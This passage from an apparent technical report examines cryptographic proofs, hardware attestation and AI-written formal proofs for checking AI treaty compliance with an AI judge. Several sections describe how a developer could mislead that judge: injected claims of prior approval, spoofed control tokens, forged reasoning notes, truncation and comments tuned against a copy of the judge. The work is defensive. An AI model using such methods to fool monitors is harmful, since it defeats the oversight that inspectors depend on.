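The rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, with the original. The score fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on school mathematics problems. On Wikipedia text, the integer version predicted a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, compared with 4.5% for an ordinary 8-bit version. About a third of the loss came from low precision in the attention step, where the model decides which earlier tokens are relevant. More precision there would make proving take about 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long for 16,384.

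A company that sells access to a model has to worry that the integer version differs from the product its customers know. Treaty parties can avoid this problem by naming the integer version as the judge and measuring its error rates on their test repositories, because the original model then plays no part in the inspection.

### Sumcheck and lookups

A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a sum of products. Provers check such sums with a method from the early 1990s called sumcheck. Suppose the prover claims that

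2·5 + 3·1 + 1·2 + 4·3 = 27.

The verifier could check all four products, but sumcheck lets her replace the claim with one about only two.

1. The prover blends the first half of each list into the second half. With a variable X, the list (2, 3, 1, 4) becomes (2 − X, 3 + X), which is (2, 3) at X = 0 and (1, 4) at X = 1. The list (5, 1, 2, 3) becomes (5 − 3X, 1 + 2X).
2. She multiplies the blended lists entry by entry, adds the results and sends the polynomial g(X) = 13 − 4X + 5X².
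3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 13 + 14 = 27.
4. He picks a random X, say 3, and computes g(3) = 46. The prover now has to show that the lists (−1, 6) and (−4, 7) give 46, which they do, since 4 + 42 = 46.

Each round halves the lists, so a sum of 32,768 products takes 15 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs one number from each list and gets it from the commitments.

A prover who claims 28 has to send a different polynomial in step 2. Two different polynomials of this kind agree for at most two values of X, and Sable draws X from about 2^124 possibilities, so the cheater is almost certainly left with a false claim about a shorter sum, which the last round exposes. Sable's overall soundness error, 2^−103, is larger because other parts of the proof contribute bigger errors.

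For a whole matrix product, the verifier first combines the rows and columns with random factors, which reduces the claim to a single sum. The work of proving it then grows with the sizes of the two matrices. One of the larger matrix multiplications in Qwen2.5-32B takes 580 billion products for 4,096 tokens, but the two matrices have only 160 million entries between them.

Much of the remaining work comes from steps that aren't sums of products, such as exponentials. The parties fix a table of inputs and rounded outputs beforehand, and the prover shows that every pair she used is in it. Suppose a small table contains the pairs (0, 1024), (1, 377) and (2, 139), and the model looked up the first pair once and the second twice. The verifier's random numbers turn each pair into a single number, v₁, v₂ and v₃. The prover then shows that, at a random point Z,

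1/(Z − v₁) + 1/(Z − v₂) + 1/(Z − v₂) = 1/(Z − v₁) + 2/(Z − v₂).

The left side lists the lookups, and the right side counts how often each table entry occurs. If she had used the false pair (1, 400), the left side would contain a fraction that no term on the right could match.

A cheater could exploit the arithmetic being modulo p, because p copies of the same false fraction add up to zero. Sable's p is about 2.1 billion, and a proof for 4,096 tokens involves 108 billion lookups, which leaves room for that many copies. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups.

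### Proving costs since 2024

The first system to prove inference for language models of a useful size was zkLLM, published in 2024. It took more than 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion parameters.

FlashProve came out on November 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for customers to confirm which model answered them, since a provider might quietly substitute a cheaper one. The paper adds that such proofs could help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements. The team included researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains.

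FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from 2025 that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much as running it on a fully loaded server.

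Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three choices. The prover's work grows with the number of parameters each token uses, it handles many requests together after the model has answered them, and it loads the weights one layer at a time, so one GPU is enough. Batching raises the prover's speed from 17 tokens per second with a single request to 111 with 24.

Solberg compares the systems by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters each token uses. The last column gives the result in trillionths of a second.

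| System | Model | Tokens in one batch or proof | GPU | Proving time | Time per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 |

The newer systems are roughly 50 times as fast as zkLLM by this measure, except for Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Newer GPUs account for part of the speedup. At public rental prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, work by Bing-Jyue Chen's group and others makes real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

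A FlashProve proof is 18.8 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 141 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one core. Two governments could easily handle either proof, but a phone could not.

FlashProve's developers proved their protocol complete, sound and zero-knowledge in Lean, a proof assistant. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast verifier, written in C++, has agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that people must still check by hand that the Lean statements match the published protocol and the running code. Solberg's proofs for Sable are on paper, and machine-checked proofs are a later goal.

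### Hiding the evidence instead of the weights

These systems mostly serve a customer who wrote the prompt, received the answer and wants to know which secret model produced it. In a compliance check with an open judge, both sides have the model and the prompt is secret. The table shows what the verifier can see.

| | Weights | Input | Judge's notes | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
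| Sable | Public | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| FlashProve-Next | Hidden | Request visible, added prompts hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| Maverick | Public | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Needed for clause B | May be public | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes an independent researcher's project that has little in common with Anthropic's system besides the name. The project comes closest to what the treaty needs because it hides any instructions that a provider adds to a customer's request. A developer could in principle include its repository in these hidden instructions.

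*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, can hide the input too, but only from the computer that runs the model. It is designed for people who want to use someone else's GPUs without revealing their prompts, and the person who wrote the prompt also checks the result.

Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals randomly chosen parts of the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would expose every weight. That would be harmless for a judge model whose weights are already public, but the revealed parts also include numbers that the model computed from the developer's code.

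Hiding the input is a fairly small additional step. A zero-knowledge proof can hide any part of the witness, so engineers could put the repository in the witness and have the circuit compare its hash with the developer's commitment. Solberg's circuit for BLAKE3, a common hash function, takes about three microseconds per 64-byte block, so hashing a 40-megabyte repository would add about two seconds.

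Once the input is hidden, the inspecting party can't see what else the developer has put into it. Before the first file, the developer could add a sentence stating that inspectors have already approved the code. The circuit therefore has to check that the model received only the agreed question and the committed files.

The proof also has to check how the text was converted into tokens. The same text can usually be split in several ways, and the developer could choose an unusual split that the model reads badly. The developer could also insert control tokens, which mark where one speaker stops and another begins, so that part of a file looks like an instruction from the inspecting party. In Song's design, the proof covers the conversion into tokens, and only the fixed template can supply control tokens.

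### The notes before the verdict

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single output token, the model's first choice after a given text. This is enough for a yes-or-no verdict if the judge answers immediately.

If the judge writes notes before its verdict, the verdict depends on those notes. A developer who only had to prove the last token could replace them with notes concluding that the scorer is used only for evaluation and that there is no violation. Because these would appear to be the model's own reasoning, its verdict would very likely agree with them, and the developer could prove that verdict without cheating in the cryptography. The proof therefore has to cover every token of the notes.

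Proving that the model wrote a text doesn't take much more computation than proving that it read a text of the same length. A model writes one token at a time, but the prover already has the finished text and can process all positions in one pass. Sable proves whole replies this way, including the random choices made using an agreed seed.

A Sable proof also shows that the model stopped where it was supposed to. Without this check, a developer could shorten "No violation in the scorer. However, the configuration file…" to "No violation in the scorer." FlashProve accepts the shortened reply as complete.

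FlashProve has an option to check every token of a stored reply, but this option accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice. As with the rounding tolerance in DiFR, a developer could look for a version of the notes that stays within this tolerance and ends in a pass. Requiring the first choice at every position would be safer for an inspection.

### When an honest prover has no proof

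A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond its statement, but a company's failure to produce one can leak information about its secret model. Song raises this problem for companies that serve a model in floating point and then try to prove the answer with an integer version. On ordinary text, FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original produce different next tokens at 7% to 9% of positions. When they differ in a reply, an honest company can't prove the answer it gave. Whether they differ depends on numbers inside the model that are supposed to stay secret.

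Naming the integer version as the judge removes this mismatch. However, Sable's integer model has no defined result if certain intermediate numbers grow too large, and an honest prover then cannot complete the proof.

Suppose an inspecting party believes that a developer uses one of two training methods. The prover fails on one question in a thousand when the code is for the first method, and never when it is for the second. Over 1,000 questions, the first method would cause at least one failure with probability 63%, so a complete set of proofs is evidence for the second. A limit of 20 questions reduces that probability to 2%. Song shows that any failure rate above zero eventually lets an observer tell two secrets apart.

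If the parties treat a missing proof as a sign of a violation, they will sometimes accuse a compliant developer whose code happened to cause an overflow. But if they excuse it, a violator can add a file designed to cause one.

The simplest solution is to define a result for every input. Sable already does this in some steps by replacing a number that is too large with the largest permitted one. If every step did this, every repository would have a verdict and a proof of it. Capping numbers this way might make the judge's answers worse on unusual files, but the parties could measure that in their tests.

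### Ten million tokens in short pieces

The developer's repository contains ten million tokens, far more than either prover can handle at once. The following figures assume that the developer splits it into pieces and the judge gives a separate verdict on each. The figures leave out the judge's notes and the question, which the developer would have to repeat in every piece.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
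|---|---|---|
| Tokens per piece | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Number of pieces | 9,766 | 2,442 |
| Proving time on one GPU | 25 hours | 63 hours |
| GPU cost | $50 at $2 per hour | $156 at $2.50 per hour |
| Size of all proofs | 183 GB | 345 GB |
| Checking time on one core | 57 hours | 13 hours |

These are small sums for an AI developer. The developer also can't skip a piece. If the commitment is a Merkle tree with one entry per piece, the inspecting party can check that it has a proof for each entry.

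The quality of the verdicts is a much bigger problem. A piece of 1,024 tokens is about a hundred lines of code, too little to show what most programs are for. The safety team's scorer and the configuration line that connects it to the training program would almost certainly be in different pieces. To show the judge every pair of half-sized pieces, the developer would need 191 million proofs, which would take 56 years on one H100.

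False alarms would add up too. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless piece in a thousand, a compliant repository of about 10,000 pieces will set off about ten alarms. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole repository at 2%, the judge could make this mistake only about once in 500,000 pieces.

Nearly ten thousand separate verdicts would also exceed any reasonable question budget, and each alarm would reveal to the inspecting party which piece of the repository caused it. The developer could avoid both problems with a recursive proof, in which the prover shows that it has checked many other proofs and found them valid. The inspecting party would receive a single proof that no piece had caused an alarm. Solberg estimates that a first recursive layer would add about 10% to the work of a Sable proof, but has built only parts of that layer.

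Longer pieces would be better for the judge. Sable can already prove 16,384 tokens at once for 28 cents, which would bring the cost for the repository to about $170. noze reports that one startup's prover also handles about 16,000 tokens, though the startup describes its results as alpha.

Beyond that length, attention becomes the largest part of the work because the model compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. At 16,384 tokens, attention accounts for about half of Sable's proving work. By extrapolation, a proof for 900,000 tokens would take one GPU about a week and cost roughly $425, and twelve such proofs would cover the repository for about $5,000. That would be affordable, but Sable's GPU runs out of memory at 32,000 tokens, so someone would first have to find a way to divide the work.

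The judge would also have to be a better model than Qwen2.5-32B, which dates from 2024, or Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025. Merbaum and colleagues point to the open model Kimi K3, which outperformed Claude models at designing web interfaces in July 2026, but running it requires a GPU cluster worth $550,000 to $1 million. If proving had the same overhead as in FlashProve, that cluster would need three to four days to prove an hour of its own reading.

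### Signed reports from hardware

A signed report from a trusted execution environment (TEE) is evidence that the judge ran, and it takes much less computation to produce than a zero-knowledge proof because the judge runs at close to its usual speed. The TEE also hides the input without any special cryptography.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge proposed using TEEs for AI regulation. In their scheme, called Attestable Audits, the hardware runs a safety test on a model and signs the result. The model's owner doesn't have to reveal the weights, and the auditor doesn't have to reveal the test questions. A clause B inspection would need the same arrangement, with the repository in place of the weights and the AI judge in place of the test.

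In the same year, several research groups broke major manufacturers' TEEs with physical attacks. They placed inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory, watched or altered the data passing through, and in some cases recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against such attacks, since a cloud customer can expect the data center to keep intruders out.

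Under a treaty, the likely attacker owns the data center, so both sides would have to guard the machine, for example in a sealed room with cameras from each side. Song adds that attestation depends on the manufacturer's root keys and on firmware without exploitable flaws. A proof of execution requires no trust in the developer's hardware.

Maverick suggests a way to reduce the amount of trusted hardware needed. A small computer that both sides trust could hold the conversation with the judge and send the large matrix multiplications to the developer's own GPUs. Those GPUs are allowed to see the code because the developer owns it, but the small computer has to check their results.

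Merbaum and colleagues use an error-correcting code to spread a single mistake in a result over many positions, so that random checks are likely to find it. Without the code, 100 random checks would find one wrong number among 16,384 only 0.6% of the time. If the mistake changes at least 20% of the encoded positions, the chance that 100 random checks all miss it is about one in five billion. The part of the encoding that takes the most computation depends only on the public weights, so the parties can prepare it once.

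The GPUs do almost no extra work, and the model loses very little accuracy because the small computer returns to floating point between multiplications. Using this method, a desktop computer with a 16-gigabyte GPU ran Llama 4 at 24 to 33 tokens per second. In a test on single multiplications, the method was up to 195 times faster than a sumcheck method like the one in DeepProve, another recent prover for language models. But the small computer has access to the whole repository, so the developer has to be sure that it releases only the verdict.

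### Checking random parts of a run

Checking only part of the computation also saves the prover work. In a lightweight proof of inference, the prover commits to all intermediate values in a Merkle tree and opens a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. It works well for catching a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, because two different models usually have clearly different intermediate values, and a company that cheats on thousands of requests will eventually be caught.

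A violator under clause B has to cheat only once. It can run the right model and then change a few values near the end of the computation to turn a narrow alarm into a pass. Checking a few random paths would probably miss the change. The opened values also come from the secret code, so the developer would need additional protection for them.

FlashProve-Next combines random checks with zero knowledge. It lets a company run its model in ordinary floating point and records the intermediate results. Afterwards, the prover picks random blocks of the computation and shows that each block's output matches its recorded inputs, within a small rounding error. Because every block starts from the recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer, and honest runs should almost never fail. In Song's tests, none of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows failed.

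The guarantee depends on how much of the computation is wrong, with a default threshold of 50%. If at least half is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is at most 2^−105, low enough to withstand a cheater who makes 2^64 attempts. The guarantee doesn't cover a run in which slightly less than half of the computation or of the generated tokens is wrong.

That is reasonable for catching a company that wants to save money, but a verdict can depend on one token. If the judge writes 10,000 tokens of notes and the developer changes only the last token, 0.01% of the output is wrong. Detecting that with the same certainty would take more than 700,000 random checks, so the prover might as well check every token. If the judge answers without notes, the single token is the whole output, so the prover always checks it, but nearly half of the computation behind it could still be wrong.

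FlashProve-Next is also at an early stage. Its complete proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time and had a soundness error of about one in a million. Song has not yet proved that this faster version is zero-knowledge. For a judge whose answer matters only once, a full proof seems worth the extra computation.

### Valid proofs of a wrong verdict

Suppose the developer connects the scorer to the training program and has FlashProve check the repository in pieces. The judge finds no violation in the piece that holds the scorer or the piece that holds the configuration line. All 9,766 proofs are valid even though the repository violates clause B.

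A prover that could handle the whole repository at once would prevent this particular mistake. The judge would then receive both files together, but it might still accept a comment that calls the scorer "for evaluation only". The developer could have tried different comments on its own copy of the judge until one worked. The proof would show that the agreed model had read every committed file and answered "no violation", and the inspecting party couldn't notice the mistake because it can't see the files.

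## Having a model write claims that a proof can check

The parties can also combine AI models and zero-knowledge proofs by having a model use its judgment to find something that a simple program can check. Once the check succeeds, nobody has to rely on the model.

### Answers that come with a proof

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small models to compute greatest common divisors and prove their answers correct. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. A model can prove this by supplying the numbers −1 and 3, because 84·(−1) + 30·3 = 6. The verifier, a short program, checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. An answer of 12 fails because 12 doesn't divide 30, and an answer of 3 fails because 84a + 30b is a multiple of 6 for all integers a and b. No wrong answer can pass, so the soundness error is zero.

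Such a model is called self-proving, and two separate guarantees apply to it:

- **Soundness** is a property of the verifier, as in other proof systems, and holds for every input and every prover.
- **Verifiability** is a property of the model. For inputs drawn at random from a given population, Pr[verifier accepts the model's answer] ≥ v.

Even if a model is 99% accurate on average, a user can't be sure that the one answer she needs is correct. With a self-proving model, the average only determines how often she gets an answer she can use. Soundness protects her from accepting a wrong answer on any input, even if somebody built the model to deceive her.

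The models had 6.3 million parameters and worked with numbers up to 10,000. An ordinary model found the right divisor 99.8% of the time but couldn't prove it. A model trained on examples of accepted proofs gave a right answer with a valid proof for 60.3% of inputs. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78.3%. Adding the calculation's intermediate steps to the examples worked best, at 96.0%. That model's answers were right 98.6% of the time, so for 2.6% of inputs it had the right answer but no valid proof. In an inspection, those cases would be false alarms.

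Amit and colleagues demonstrated the method only on this task, and each new ability needs its own model. In theory, the method extends to a huge range of mathematical questions, but somebody first has to define the right answer and write a verifier for it, and Clause B has no such definition.

Other researchers train the verifier too, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies verifiers that reject every false chain of reasoning for most problems drawn from some population. Such a verifier would reject any false argument a developer made about a typical repository, but the developer also chooses the repository and could pick an unusual one on which the verifier might fail.

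### From secret code to a checked claim

For claims about software, the simple program can be a proof checker like the one in Lean. The procedure would work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its repository.
2. A model reads the code and writes a formal property, an exact statement about what the code can or can't do.
3. The developer makes sure that the property contains no secrets and shows it to the inspecting party, which accepts it or asks for a stronger one.
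4. The model writes a formal proof that the code has the property.
5. The developer runs the proof checker in a zkVM and proves in zero knowledge that it accepts the formal proof for the committed code.

In symbols, the developer proves that it knows code c, random padding r and a formal proof p such that

Com(c, r) = h and Check(P, c, p) = accept.

The commitment h and the property P are public, while c, r and p stay secret.

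The inspecting party doesn't need to know which model wrote p. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The developer could use a secret model, a biased one or a team of engineers to write p. The parties don't have to agree on weights, repeat a run exactly or build a sealed environment.

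A model can also tailor its argument to one program, which a fixed analysis tool can't do. In the earlier example, a taint analysis reported a path from the safety team's scorer to the training program because both used the same results folder. A model might be able to prove that the training program never opens the files that the scorer writes there.

If the model finds no proof, the inspecting party learns little. The code may violate the property, or it may comply in a way that the model couldn't prove.

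### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running programs on large numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are about 10^241 of length 100 bytes alone. The proof project turned existing fuzz tests into formal properties that cover every input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that a compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers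 wrote into the code).

The guarantee covers 239 test entry points, so it doesn't extend to library code that those tests never reach. It holds only for inputs under 64 megabytes. It also assumes that the processor and operating system behave like the project's mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux.

A memory-safety proof would rule out a flaw like Heartbleed in the code it covers. But a program that deliberately copied its users' passwords to a file could still exit normally without a memory error.

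OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs are in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and come to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 processor instructions took roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. It separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. That property is closer to what a treaty needs, because it covers what the code should do as well as which errors it must avoid.

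Models can now write very long proofs without much help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Proving claims about the developer's training code would still be difficult, because the code is much larger than these test programs and starts jobs on thousands of machines.

### Checking a formal proof in zero knowledge

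Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, which lets someone show that they have a valid Lean proof of a public theorem without revealing the proof. It handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in at most 4.5 minutes each. It leaves out some features of Lean and relies on hand-written circuits.

A student project at MIT avoided both limitations by running a complete Lean checker in a zkVM. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this took for three very simple theorems.

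| Theorem | Lean checker alone | zkVM proof without zero knowledge | zkVM proof with zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not not not A" implies "not A" | 1.2 ms | 12 s | 15 min |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 105 s | 19 min |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 120 s | 16 min |

Most of the time in the last column goes into a final step that stays the same size however long the formal proof is. The time in the third column grows with the formal proof. For the two theorems about addition, it was about 46,000 times as long as Lean needed alone. At that rate, proving that Lean had checked a formal proof would take more than five years if the check itself took an hour. Faster zkVMs could shorten this greatly. By the earlier estimate for OpenVM, 64 GPUs could prove an hour of checking in about three hours.

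The system would also need to handle theorems about secret code. zkPi hides the proof but not the theorem, and a theorem about the developer's repository contains the repository. The circuit therefore has to hash the code, compare the hash with the commitment and build the theorem from that same code. Otherwise, the developer could prove a theorem about a different, harmless program.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that binds a secret program to a commitment and proves that the program meets a public specification. It can prove, for example, that a program trying to connect to a network never waits forever. The proof assigns a whole number to each state of the program. The number never rises, and it falls at every step that must not go on forever. Since the number can't fall below zero, those steps must eventually stop.

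Their largest successful example, a program with about two million states, took 25 minutes to prove and 3 minutes to check. For programs of that size, the method requires simple rules with linear conditions on whole numbers, which would not describe ordinary training code. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, takes a different approach. Program safety often reduces to showing that a logical formula has no solution, and their system proves this in zero knowledge.

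Nobody appears to have taken an AI-written proof about a secret program and shown in zero knowledge that a checker accepts it yet. Claude's proofs for the libraries are in Rocq, while zkPi and the MIT project check Lean proofs.

The checker also has to withstand a developer who is trying to cheat. Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, without publishing the algorithm. As Wang and colleagues recount, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's checking code to make a valid proof for an even faster algorithm, which it didn't have.

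*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests AI models on mathematical conjectures, uses a checker called Comparator to guard against dishonest submissions. Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the agreed statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each step. Axioms must be restricted because a developer who could add the axiom 1 = 2 could prove anything.

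### Choosing the property

A computer can check that the code has the property, but people still have to judge whether the property captures the treaty clause. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that when the company had Claude formalize a cryptographic proof, people spent most of their time reviewing the definitions and statements, over dozens of iterations. A full protocol can require reviewers to read a thousand lines of Lean. Claude made this easier by producing a document with the Lean and English versions side by side.

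For clause B, the parties might start with the simple property that no training job calls any function on an agreed list of functions that score AI research tasks. This is weaker than the clause, because a developer could copy a scoring function under a new name, or have a separate program run the scorer and save the results in a file that the training job reads. The program that records researchers' keystrokes as training data also doesn't need a scorer.

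The property is also too strict in one respect. A training job might call the scorer every hour only so that the safety team can watch for dangerous abilities. That job would fail the property without violating clause B.

A better property would concern the scorer's effect on the trained model. Let W(s) be the final weights when the scorer returns the results s and everything else stays the same. The parties could require that

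W(s) = W(s′) for all possible results s and s′.

This lets the safety team monitor training and rules out passing scores through a file. It still misses a copied function that isn't on the list. It also misses an engineer who reads the scores and decides by hand which version of the model to keep training, because her decision isn't part of the code.

The parties can discuss all of this in public while the code stays secret. They can publish a draft property and invite researchers to invent repositories that satisfy it but violate the clause. AI models can search for such repositories too. Because the examples contain none of the developer's code, both sides can inspect them, agree on whether they violate the clause, and amend the property. The developer can study the final version just as closely, so the parties need to do this testing before relying on it.

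They should also write the first draft from the treaty text, before any model reads the developer's code. A developer whose training job reads its scores from a file would gladly propose the property about function calls. The developer's model could still suggest changes later if compliant code failed.

Shumailov and colleagues mention that a model in a sealed environment could write the circuit that cryptography then evaluates. The inspecting party would have to trust the model to translate the clause correctly, unless it could read the circuit and judge the translation itself.

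A detailed property can reveal secrets even if the zero-knowledge proof is perfect. Berrang and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, only one possible program could fit a public specification. In the clause B example, a public list of scoring functions could show the inspecting party which research skills the developer tests. To avoid this, the developer could put the list in a secret register inside the repository, and the property could refer to "every function in the register". A reader who understands the code would then have to check that the register is complete.

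### One commitment for both clauses

An AI judge could do that reading. The parties can divide the work so that each method does what it is best at.

| What to check | Method | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every run in the logs stays within the limit of clause A | Zero-knowledge proof | The logs are incomplete or count operations wrongly |
| No registered function affects the trained weights | AI-written formal proof, checked in zero knowledge | Scores influence training through people's decisions |
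| The register is complete, and nothing else in the code violates clause B | AI judge in a sealed environment | The judge misunderstands the code or the developer misleads it |

The second row will have to wait until someone builds the missing parts. The parties could begin with the first and third, using a zero-knowledge proof for clause A and an AI judge for the whole of clause B:

1. At the end of each month, the developer makes separate commitments to its training logs and its repository, hashes the two together and publishes the result, h.
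2. It proves in zero knowledge that the logs behind h satisfy clause A.
3. It loads the repository into the sealed environment, along with the commitment to the logs. The environment computes the repository's commitment itself and confirms that the two together hash to h.
4. The AI judge reads the repository, and the environment signs the verdict together with h.
5. The inspecting party accepts the result only if the proof and the verdict refer to the same h.

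The developer then can't use one month's logs for the proof and another month's repository for the judge. But it could still commit to genuine logs and an unrelated repository. To prevent this, each run's log could include a hash of the code it used, and the circuit for clause A could check that this code is in the committed repository. A developer that trained a model with hidden code would then have to falsify the hash or leave the run out of the logs.

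To discover either deception, the inspecting party would still need outside evidence, such as records of network traffic.

This arrangement also spares the AI judge tasks it does badly, such as adding up the training logs. If the parties later add the formal proof, the judge won't have to trace every path from the scorer to the training program either. A false alarm about clause B doesn't weaken the proof for clause A.

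The inspecting party still has no soundness bound for clause B as a whole. The developer could copy the scorer under a harmless name, leave it out of the register and connect it to the training program. If the judge overlooks the copy, the proof for clause A and the formal proof about the registered functions both remain valid, and the developer passes the inspection.
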